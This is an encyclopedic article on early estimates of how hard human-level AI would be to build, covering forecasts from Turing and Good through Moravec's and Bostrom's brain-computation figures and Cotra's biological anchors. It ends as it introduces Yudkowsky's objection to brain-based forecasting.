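# Early estimates of how hard human-level AI is, and the analogies used to argue about them

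## Who made the estimates and what they were estimating

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is, roughly, a machine that can do the full range of mental work a person can. Between 1950 and about 2012, a fairly small number of scientists, engineers and enthusiasts tried to estimate how hard such a machine would be to build, in terms of how large a computer it would need, how many people would have to work on it, and what year it might arrive. Because no such machine existed to measure, they reasoned from things they knew something about, such as the human brain, biological evolution, the aeroplane and the Manhattan Project. Much of their debate was about whether those comparisons held.

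### The founders, the mailing lists and the builders

The earliest estimates came from founders of computing and AI. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had described the general-purpose computer in 1936, published his in 1950. I. J. Good, a statistician and Turing's colleague in wartime codebreaking, published at least four between 1959 and 1970. In the United States, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell helped write one of the first programs that could prove theorems. Marvin Minsky worked on AI at MIT, and John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963.

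By the mid-1970s most of the field had grown wary of such talk. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed past forecasts and found few experts after about 1973 who discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. In the 1990s transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond present human limits, took the subject up again, mostly by email. They spent two weeks of September 1998 on the Extropians email list arguing about the Singularity, by which they meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and the rapid change they expected to follow. The list's *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) includes messages from Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who had popularised the term, the programmer Hal Finney and the economist Robin Hanson. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who turned nineteen during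 the discussion, also took part. Hanson complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so no single view got enough criticism to make progress.

The same people repeatedly founded new venues for the argument. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the first message on SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), a mailing list about transhumanism and superintelligent AI, went out on 6 February 2000. That July, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. From 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 Yudkowsky's essays moved to a new community site, LessWrong. Several analogies that people still repeat come from those two sites.

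Meanwhile, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss each ran a small company that was trying to build human-level AI. In the 2000s, they and their colleagues adopted the name artificial general intelligence (AGI) to distinguish their work from the single-purpose programs that most AI researchers were writing. These builders and the transhumanists overlapped a good deal. In a collection of 65 published forecasts, Muehlhauser counted 18 from the futurists of the 1990s lists and their regular correspondents, and 5 from the AI scientists of the years before 1971. The contractors who assembled the collection worked with the Singularity Institute's successor, so they may have found mainly forecasts by people they knew.

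### Three meanings of "difficulty"

Someone who asks how hard human-level AI is may be asking about computing power (the storage and speed the machine needs), work (the people, money and new ideas), or calendar time (the years until the machine exists). An answer to one of these does not yield the others. A passing calculation in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) is an example.

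Turing guessed that a program good enough to carry on a conversation would need a store of about 10^9 binary digits. He estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, filling the store by hand would take one person a million days, or sixty people about fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

Turing's labour estimate follows from his storage estimate only if people have to write every digit. To avoid this, he immediately proposed programming the mind of a child, which he hoped would be "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then teaching it. This plan needs the same storage but reduces the programming to an unknown fraction. It also adds the work of teaching, which he assumed would be about as much as educating a human child. The labour estimate does not determine the date either, because the date depends on how many people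 do the work. A million days of work would take sixty people fifty years or three hundred people about ten, and it would never be finished if nobody paid for it. If the job also depends on an idea that no one has yet had, hiring more people may not shorten it at all.

McCarthy had this last case in mind in 1977, when he told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. Muehlhauser quotes his estimate of the calendar time as five to 500 years. McCarthy's mock precision about the work is consistent with his hundredfold range for the date.

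People who did not distinguish the senses misunderstood each other. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky doubted, but thought it possible, that the IBM 704, a computer of the mid-1950s, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas given only more memory. He was ready to bet that with the right program it could read print faster than a human. These claims were about computing power, but John Pierce of Bell Labs asked about time, replying that they were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?"

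### The founders' forecasts

Turing's forecast was about his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. He believed that in about fifty years, so around 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes. Passing this test would take much less than the full range of mental work. Turing did hope that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but he didn't say when.

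Turing based his storage figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which in 1950 ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He inclined to the low end, supposed that the brain used most of its store for keeping visual impressions, and arrived at 10^9 or less for the game. (He noted that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* came to twice that.) The Manchester computer he was using held about 165,000 digits, some six thousand times too few, but he thought a store of 10^7 was already practicable. He did not consider speed a problem, since electronic parts ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. That left programming as the remaining problem. He offered no calculation to support allowing fifty years for it, and his sum about the sixty workers takes the fifty years as given.

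In 1959, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought "odds on". He never defined "really useful", though he expected that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design a better one and set off an "explosion" in science and technology.

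He gave sensible reasons for and against early success, but the number 20 does not follow from them. He thought the number of neurons in the human cortex, about five billion, made early success less likely. But he expected electronic units to be cheap, small and perhaps a million times faster than neurons within ten years. He also thought evolution was "extremely wasteful and blind", while a designer could select intelligently, though he granted that evolution had had a long time and a wide area to work in.

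Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good gave a date of 1978. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms appeared only in the last million or so, so he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and matching a baby Newton's only slightly more than that. Muehlhauser reports Good's cost estimate as 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Good based it on the number of neurons and their connections, and added that it might be too high because electronic parts would be so much faster than neurons.

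In 1965, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* set a still more ambitious goal, a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He expected it to contain a very large artificial neural net that learned from reward and punishment. He estimated that simulating every neuron at ten dollars each would cost about a hundred billion dollars, but doubted that anyone would spend more than £100 million, well under one per cent of that. He kept his forecast anyway, relying on his own judgement, and described his conclusions as "primarily the opinions of the writer". In 1970 he moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

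Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, is the text of a banquet address that Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of qualitative statements. They also predicted that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive" with the range open to the human mind, but gave no date beyond "a visible future". They could point to working programs, which are described in the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, Simon and Newell's own program found proofs in logic, and others played fair draughts,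 designed small electric motors or composed counterpoint. Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few".

In 1960 Simon went further, with the often-quoted prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant a human-level machine, because the same passage goes on to say where people would keep a comparative advantage. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's list of the advantages people still held in 1960, which begins with the brain as "a flexible general-purpose problem-solving device". This context is weaker evidence than it first seems, because comparative advantage depends on relative efficiency. A machine could outdo people at every job and still leave them the jobs where its lead was smallest. Simon may therefore have meant the prediction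 literally and been qualifying only its implications for employment.

Minsky made similar forecasts. In 1961, at 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" "within a generation", and as evidence he again cited programs that played games, did abstract mathematics and handled some ordinary language. A much bolder forecast attributed to him deserves less trust. Darrach (1970) quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser points out that the article is careless elsewhere, giving Turing's first name as "Ronald".

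Simon and Minsky extrapolated from a handful of narrow programs to the whole of human thought. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, attribute this partly to a belief that a few principles underlay all intelligent behaviour and that researchers could isolate them in chess as well as anywhere. On that view, one good program would be a large part of the job. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was less optimistic. In 1961 he agreed that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain, but only if someone could describe the brain exactly, which nobody could. Two years later he judged that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

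### Arguing from likeness

The forecasters had no earlier thinking machine on which to base their estimates, whereas an engineer pricing a bridge can look up what earlier bridges cost. They had programs that did parts of the job, but they could not tell how large those parts were. Turing wrote that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and he called two of the comparisons he offered "recitations tending to produce belief".

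An argument from analogy takes two things that share some features and infers that a further feature of one also belongs to the other. Suppose one of two houses has faulty wiring. If the same electrician wired both, there is good reason to worry about the other house, but a green front door on each would be no reason to worry. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on the reason for thinking that the shared features make the further one likely, which people who argue by analogy often leave out.

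Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile, the early form of nuclear reactor, but named nothing in a mind or a machine that corresponds to the pile's size. The disturbance caused by an incoming neutron dies away in a small pile, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile. Size matters because a neutron is less likely to escape from a larger pile before it hits something. Turing suggested that most minds respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, and that a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical" in the same way, but left the question open. Good borrowed the vocabulary in 1959, when he wrote that no mechanical brain would be very useful until it neared "the critical size". He did propose a mechanism, a machine that designs better machines, but the critical size can't be estimated from it.

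Simon would have objected to calling his own case an analogy. In a remark that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, he denied that the mind as computer was a metaphor and said he regarded programs that simulate thought as psychological theories. If he was right, a program that proves theorems the way people do is direct evidence about thinking. The remaining questions are whether the program really works as people do and whether the rest of thought resembles theorem-proving.

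In the 1998 discussion, Finney carefully reworked a popular analogy. People on the Extropians list often compared the gap between posthumans, beings far beyond present human abilities, and humans to the gap between humans and insects. Insects understand nothing about people, they argued, so people could expect to understand nothing about posthumans. Finney noticed that the parallel fails because insects probably don't understand anything. He replaced understanding with something insects do have, the crude model of the world that evolution has built into them. By that measure insects cope with people rather well. Butterflies avoid large animals, and fleas, lice and cockroaches thrive in human company. Finney therefore reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that people might hope to predict some simple things about posthumans, much as ants manage to do with us.

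## Estimates from the computing power of the brain

Turing and Good mostly counted the brain's parts. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who trained at Stanford and then worked at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to measure how much work those parts do. He reasoned that if a program does the same job as a part of the brain, the computer speed it needs can be used to estimate that part's computing power, which can then be scaled up by size to estimate the whole brain's.

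The result specifies the computer's speed but not its program. To forecast human-level AI, Moravec and the writers who followed him also had to argue that the programs would be developed once computers were fast enough.

### From the retina to the whole brain

In the early 1970s, Moravec was trying to get Stanford's PDP-10 to see in three dimensions, but the computer, which ran at just under a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), was far too slow. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser, McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theory was missing. Moravec compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and estimated that the brain performs about 10^12 operations a second, roughly a million times what the PDP-10 could do.

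Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, got a similar answer from vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sees as a picture of a million points, refreshed ten times a second. He estimated that the brain's visual tissue was about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges. From this he inferred that each picture goes through a thousand operations, which makes 10,000 whole-picture operations a second. The PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for each, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then divided this figure by about ten, because a computer does not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

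His best-known version is in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, and it uses only the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood the retina unusually well, and roboticists had programs that did something similar. Each of the million fibres leaving it carries a signal about one small patch of the image, indicating a difference in light across space or over time. Moravec counted this as a million edge or motion detections, repeated about ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one detection, so the sum is:

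1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

He estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying his figure for the retina's computing power by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. His dimensions support the multiplier only loosely. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and the brain has only 30,000 times the volume of a full square centimetre of retina.

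Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess alone Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to "the strange problems of chess" at one-thirtieth efficiency, and took the closeness of the match as support for his estimate.

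This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Ten years earlier, Moravec's estimate for the brain had been ten times lower. That estimate would have put Kasparov's efficiency at about a third, which Moravec could also have called plausible. Only a very large mismatch, such as a champion machine with a millionth of the estimated power, would have been evidence against the method.

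The lower figure, 10^13 operations a second, comes from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which uses the same calculation for the retina but scales up by the number of neurons. For the 1998 estimate he scaled by volume instead, arguing that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The choice of scaling method matters more than the tenfold difference between the two estimates suggests. By the 1998 paper's counts, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would have multiplied the retina's figure by only 1,000, for a total of 10^12.

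### Counting synapses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom went by the brain's wiring and so needed no program for comparison. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper he first wrote in 1997, took 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. He supposed that signals cross each synapse 100 times a second on average and that each signal contains about 5 bits:

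10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17 bits a second.

Bostrom rounded this to 10^17 and treated it as a number of operations, which assumes that a computer needs one step for each bit. He thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. For the low end he used Moravec's 10^14. He suspected that the retina wastes less of its capacity than the cortex, since evolution had probably optimised a simple job like finding edges more thoroughly than thinking.

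Bostrom then turned the range into dates with Moore's law, which he took to mean that computer speed doubles every 12 to 18 months. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Reaching 10^14 required a 67-fold increase, or about six doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 67 is 6.1). These would take until early 2004 at 12 months each, or early 2007 at 18 months each, which is close to his "between 2004 and 2008".

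He probably calculated his dates for 10^17 (2015 and 2024) from the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17. The rounded figure requires a supercomputer 67,000 times faster, or 16 doublings, which gives the end of 2013 or the end of 2021. The unrounded figure requires 17.3 doublings, which gives spring 2015 or the end of 2023, closer to his dates.

The discrepancy is small because computing power grows exponentially. Bostrom pointed out that multiplying the requirement by ten adds only three to five years. An estimate of the brain's computing power that is wrong by a factor of a thousand therefore shifts the date by ten to fifteen years, provided the doubling continues. Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, and both of his later dates fall outside that period.

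### How well the steps hold up

In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected to Moravec's scaling from the retina to the whole brain. He wrote that the retina is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute far more. He thought volume was a poor measure for such different tissues and preferred to count neurons, which would make the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina. (Sandberg concluded that Moravec's total was therefore too small, but a smaller multiplier implies that it was too large.) For his own rough estimate, he assumed that the cortex has 10^8 columns of about a hundred neurons each, with 10^14 links between columns and 100 spikes a second on each link. At one instruction per spike, that comes to 10^16 instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

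Moravec replied that evolution can as easily produce two small neurons as one twice the size, since both take the same materials and energy. It should therefore maximize the useful computing in each cubic millimetre, whatever the number of cells. This is a decent reason to prefer volume, but it doesn't show that the retina is typical. Moravec acknowledged that the retina, which has to be thin and transparent, might pack in more computing than ordinary brain tissue, or less if those constraints kept evolution from finding a better design, so he did not know whether his estimate was too high or too low.

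Moravec had a stronger case for rejecting counts of spikes. He wrote that what matters is "the final computation", however much "fuss" the tissue makes in doing it. Another commentator, Paul Hughes, thought that tiny structures inside neurons might raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that if such structures helped the retina detect edges, his method had already included their work. This answer holds as long as the retina only detects edges and motion, a condition Moravec stated himself.

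Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, took up these methods two decades later in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than thirty experts. He gave estimates from the retina little weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and it was still unclear how much computing power it would take to imitate it fully. Estimates based on some recent neural-network models of retinal cells were higher, but he trusted those even less.

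A harder problem is what program the computer would run. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions a second, divided among 10^11 neurons, gives each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure assumes very efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of about a thousand neurons. Programmers knew what such groups do in the retina, but nobody knew what they do in most of the cortex. Bostrom pointed out that unless people could work out these shortcuts without first building a whole brain, they would find them only after they already had human-level AI. The requirement is therefore 10^14 instructions a second for someone who understands the brain well enough to write such programs, and nearer 10^17 for someone who can only copy it.

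The computing power needed to copy a brain depends on how detailed the copy has to be. Carlsmith estimated what it would take to determine, moment by moment, whether each of 10^11 neurons fires. This takes about 10^13 arithmetic operations a second with the very simple units of an artificial neural network, about 10^15 with a standard simplified model of a spiking neuron, and about 10^17 with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes the electrical currents through the cell's membrane. It would take 10^21 with a neural network trained to imitate one detailed model of a single cell and repeated for every neuron. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates for the whole brain that range from 10^12 to 10^28, and much of that spread comes from differences in the level of detail. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom gave estimates of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 for three increasingly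 detailed kinds of simulation.

Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent. He stressed that such figures, if sound, show how much computing power would be enough, but not the minimum needed, since a machine might do the same tasks with less computation than the brain uses.

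Moravec also estimated the brain's memory. He allowed one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, which makes 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for every MIPS. Computers had kept to about that ratio for decades, and he was pleased to find it in the brain as well. But the figure of one byte per synapse was a guess, and computers kept the ratio because customers disliked machines that were short of either speed or memory. Bostrom thought that memory would be no harder to provide than speed, but it was harder in at least one attempt at brain simulation. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all his simulated synapses, a hundred times Moravec's allowance. He didn't have that much memory, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

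### The price of a brain

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, estimated the price of hardware with the computing power of one human brain. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) offered ten million dollars as "a reasonable guess". He expected the price to halve every four years, which would bring it to about $300,000 in 2005 and $10,000 in 2025. He gave no derivation. In an afterthought, he said the guess might be 3 to 10 times too low, which at his rate of decline would delay everything by six to thirteen years.

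By Moravec's numbers, it was far lower than that. Even his modest 1988 figure would have required ten million 1-MIPS workstations, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each in the mid-1980s, for a total of more than $100 billion. Solomonoff also greatly underestimated how fast prices would fall, and the two errors nearly cancel. His trend implies that hardware equivalent to a brain would cost about $23,000 in 2020. Carlsmith noted that a V100, a processor widely used for AI, did about 10^14 operations a second and cost around $10,000 that year.

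Solomonoff used the price of a brain-equivalent of computing power to calculate what would happen after human-level AI. He let *c* be the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, with *c* = 1 for the human community alone, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending money at a rate *R* adds artificial scientists, so d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*. He assumed that computing improves faster with more scientists, so d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*, with *A* set so that the human community alone doubles *x* every four years. He took 10,000 brain-equivalents to match the human community, which would cost $100 million in 2025. If $10 million is spent each year (*R* = 0.1), the equations give an infinite *c* after about 11 years. He did not believe that *c* would become infinite, but he thought hundredfold growth in that time was very likely.

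He called a general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck, and thought it could take anywhere from one to fifty years. He did not expect hardware to delay human-level AI.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, estimated the brain's computing power at 10^16 operations a second and gave 2029 as his date for human-level AI. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, has listed these figures alongside Moravec's. If computers double in speed every year, they would take less than seven years to make up the hundredfold difference between the two men's estimates of computing power.

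### Whether programs follow the machines

McCarthy (1976) answered Moravec's first essay within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*. He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times faster, and thought that existing computers might manage it with good enough programs. He also proposed a test based on Moravec's own figures, by which a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in about 160,000 seconds, or two days. If Moravec lacked only speed, he should have been able to show a computer seeing properly, though very slowly. He had not done so, although he had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy's point is strong, because a slow machine with the right program still gives the right answer. But it leaves out that people usually find the right program by trying many wrong ones, which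 is impractical when each picture takes two days.

Moravec used the history of AI to argue that progress depended on hardware. According to his 1998 paper, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, because researchers moved from million-dollar machines to $10,000 workstations as their funding shrank. After 1990 their computers doubled in speed every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars cross-country. His strongest evidence came from chess, where computing power had not stagnated. Computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines during the decades when other AI researchers lacked them, and chess programs improved throughout that period.

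Robin Hanson found the examples selective. He wrote that many AI researchers had long avoided vision, speech and chess because they saw that computer speed limited those fields. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much their programs knew, and faster computers would not obviously help there. Moravec replied that human knowledge is mostly unconscious and would itself take enormous computing power to use. When Hanson asked whether acquiring all that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but said that "under current circumstances, I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI". Wlodzislaw Duch, a Polish specialist in computational intelligence, cited Japan's fifth-generation computer project as a case where speed had done little. The project had advertised how many logical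 inferences per second its machines would make, and in his view not much came of it.

Hanson also asked why, if computing power determined the rate of progress, funders should not dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec responded with a small model. A thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, and the computing power a given sum buys doubles every year, so they each have 10^8 MIPS in year 20. Dismissing half of them and doubling the power of the others' computers saves one year. If only ten remain, each with a $10-million-a-year supercomputer, they reach 10^8 MIPS in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time, since many advances depend on luck, and luck on "having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that unless the model included some penalty for adding more people, the best plan would be to stop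 research at once and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap. By the end of the exchange, Moravec was defending a more modest claim than his paper's. He argued that faster computers make each researcher's experiments more productive and that many researchers are still needed.

Bostrom relied less on the historical trend. He expected people to get the software by finding out how the brain learns and imitating it, and he argued that there might not be much to find out. Experimenters had rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, and that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. He reasoned that if one patch of cortex can take over another's job, the genes probably specify a few general learning rules and a rough starting layout, and a programmer would need to know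 little more than that. He made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012. He was sceptical of backpropagation, the usual method of training artificial neural networks, because it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, but engineers have since used it to train far larger networks.

Bostrom also argued that AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s was no evidence against later success, since the computers of the time had about as much power as an insect's brain. This follows if human-level AI needs at least 10^14 operations a second. The argument removes one explanation for future failure but does not address McCarthy's, which was a shortage of ideas.

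### When computers reached these speeds

Several supercomputers passed Moravec's 1988 figure of 10^13 operations a second in the early 2000s. Moravec was impressed by one at Virginia Tech, built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. In 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10^14 and passed Moravec's 1998 figure, as Bostrom noted that October in a postscript to his paper. The low end of Bostrom's forecast, 2004 to 2008, was therefore correct.

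The high end was also reached only in the years he had given. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom 2000) had predicted 10^17 operations a second before 2019, counting on a Blue Gene machine four times as fast as the one that existed in 2005. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer did about 4 × 10^17 operations a second and cost roughly a billion dollars. Moravec had cared more about affordable machines, because he thought nobody would tie up a supercomputer to do what a person could do. The V100 comfortably met his 1988 forecast of 10^13 operations a second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030. It was ten times too expensive for his more demanding 1998 target of 10^14 for $1,000 by about 2030, with ten years to go. These comparisons are rough, because an arithmetic operation on a specialised processor is not equivalent to one of Moravec's general-purpose instructions.

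Bostrom's postscripts became more cautious as the hardware arrived. In 2005 he noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and that it might need more computing power than he had estimated. The Blue Brain project in Switzerland planned to simulate a piece of cortex in much finer detail than he had assumed, and he calculated that simulating a whole brain in that detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, two hundred times his old upper figure. (Scaling the project's numbers to the 10^11 neurons in his original paper gives a figure ten times higher still.) In 2008 he explained that he had outlined "the case for" superhuman AI in the first third of the century without meaning that it was likely, and he gave it less than a 50 per cent chance by 2033.

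Moravec, interviewed in 2026 at the age of 77, thought AI was developing broadly as he had predicted. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) reports that he admitted one important misjudgement. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people wrote for particular functions, and had not foreseen neural networks that develop their abilities from data. In 1998 he did expect programs to learn more and more of their content, using factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside the robots. But he told Sandberg that more specialised kinds of learning looked much better for robots than neural nets.

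That misjudgement is relevant because his figure measures the computing needed to run a finished mind, and a neural network must first be trained. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19, a billion times as many, to train. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, called the 1988 prediction "remarkably accurate" but wanted to ask whether Moravec would now base his estimate on training, data or the efficiency of algorithms instead of the retina. By then, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra had made such an estimate, starting from Carlsmith's figures for the brain, and Yudkowsky had attacked the whole idea of forecasting AI from brains.

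## The dispute over brain-based forecasts

### How Cotra's report worked

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a finished mind. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate the computing power needed to produce one by training a large neural network on a lot of data, which had become the dominant method in AI. TAI stands for transformative AI, by which she meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs from human-level AI, because a machine could match people at mental work some years before the economy changed that much.

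Ajeya Cotra estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative AI model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody would be able to pay for them. Since nobody had trained such a model, she relied on biological anchors, which are quantities from biology that might indicate what AI will need. The research group Epoch AI published a guide to her report in 2022 that lists her six anchors and the probability she gave each.

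| Anchor | What the training has to match | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^31 to 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
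| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after anything up to 32 years | 10^37 to 10^38 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all six figures are far too low.

The lifetime anchor is closest to Moravec's approach. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 in that time. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature, and partly because a much lower figure would have implied that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had a good chance of already being transformative.

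She put most of her weight on the three neural-network anchors. She assumed that the finished model would perform 10^16 operations per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. This is ten times her central figure for the brain, to allow for cruder design. Judging by the networks of the time, a model of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The amount of data needed grows with the number of parameters, and she calculated the cost as

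training operations = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per horizon × number of horizons.

A horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A customer-service call may last several minutes, but a model could learn most of what it needs to handle one by predicting the next word, so the horizon might be close to a single word. Some abilities that evolution shaped over whole generations might need a horizon of years. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty. The middle of her medium range is about 30,000 seconds, or nine hours, and her median for that anchor implies roughly 10^14 horizons:

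10^16 × (3 × 10^4) × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34.

If the horizon is half a minute, the total is a thousand times smaller, and if it is a year, a thousand times larger.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor did about as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time. At 10^4 operations a second each, they would have performed 10^25 operations a second, or 10^41 over roughly a billion years, which she took as 10^16 seconds. Today's human population performs almost as many operations a second, but people have existed for too little of that time to affect the total much.

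Cotra combined the anchors by mixing six broad probability distributions in the proportions above. A simple average of the six medians would have depended almost entirely on the figure for worms. About 30 per cent of the weight is on anchors below the medium-horizon one, and 40 per cent is on higher anchors or the chance that all six are too low, so the median of the mixture is close to the medium-horizon figure.

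To estimate when a project could afford this, she projected three trends. She expected better algorithms to halve the required computing every two to three years, and the price of computing to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. From these trends she estimated a probability of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

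### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejected brain-based forecasting altogether. He wrote the essay as a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, so he invented his opponents' lines.

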